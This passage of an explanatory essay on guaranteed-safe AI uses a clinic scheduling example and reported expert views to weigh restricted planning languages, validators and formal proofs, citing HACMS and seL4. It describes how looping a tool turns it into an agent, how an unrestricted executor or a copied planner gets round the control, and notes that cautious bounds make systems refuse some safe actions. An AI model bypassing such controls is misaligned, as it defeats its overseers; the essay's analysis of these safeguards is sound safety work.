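| Ben learns about Ana's illness | The fixed message does not mention it | Possible |
| Ben waits week after week | Possible without a rule against it | Possible, though a person may notice |
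| Ben cannot travel on Wednesday | Possible, because the model has no atom for it | Possible, but a receptionist can ask him |

The last row shows that an open-ended reader can also prevent harm. The clinic could combine the two by letting a receptionist question or reject a plan but not add operations to it.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that AI tools will stay tools, because someone will ask the tool for the best next action as a series of robot commands, and a program that repeats the request turns the tool into an agent. For the clinic, such a loop would make it easier to postpone Ben indefinitely but would not add any operations. The loop becomes much more dangerous if someone connects the planner to an executor that accepts every command a robot can carry out. The small language protects the clinic only as long as nobody replaces the executor, and it does not stop someone else from using the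 same planner without that executor.

### Trust, usefulness and evidence

In the clinic, people have to trust the calendar, the descriptions of two operations, the validator and the executor, but not the planner. A guaranteed safe system doesn't require trust in the AI that proposes actions either, but it requires trust in a much larger model and in the evidence that the model covers what can happen. In both cases, someone also has to confirm that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. Dickson doubts that ordinary users could ever check this. The coauthor's response proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but people would then have to trust the hardware too.

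The clinic's users can do only what two operations can express. A broader model lets users attempt more, but cautious bounds make the system refuse some safe actions, such as the useful gene therapies. According to the response, many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of work. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some risky uses will remain. His point applies less to the clinic, where the planner can be a neural network as long as it outputs only the listed operations.

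The best evidence that proofs work on real systems comes from software. In HACMS, a program run by the American defense research agency DARPA, formally verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. Ammann cites this to show that the approach is possible in principle, but adds that the effort required has historically scaled poorly with system size. The proofs covered the software, not the helicopter's flight, so they support narrowing the task at least as much as they support modelling the world.

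The coauthor's response also lists passenger aviation, railways and self-driving cars as existing or near-future uses. Dickson replies in effect that self-driving cars do not come with a proof that they will not crash, because their world models are rough approximations.

The evidence for restricted planning services is thinner. Howey and colleagues used their validator on plans that people had written for space operations, which shows that such checks can be useful outside competitions. Agent-C complied fully with its rules, but only in simulated customer service. Ammann names a planning tool with checkable guarantees relative to a formal model as a possible application of the ARIA programme, but this is still a goal.
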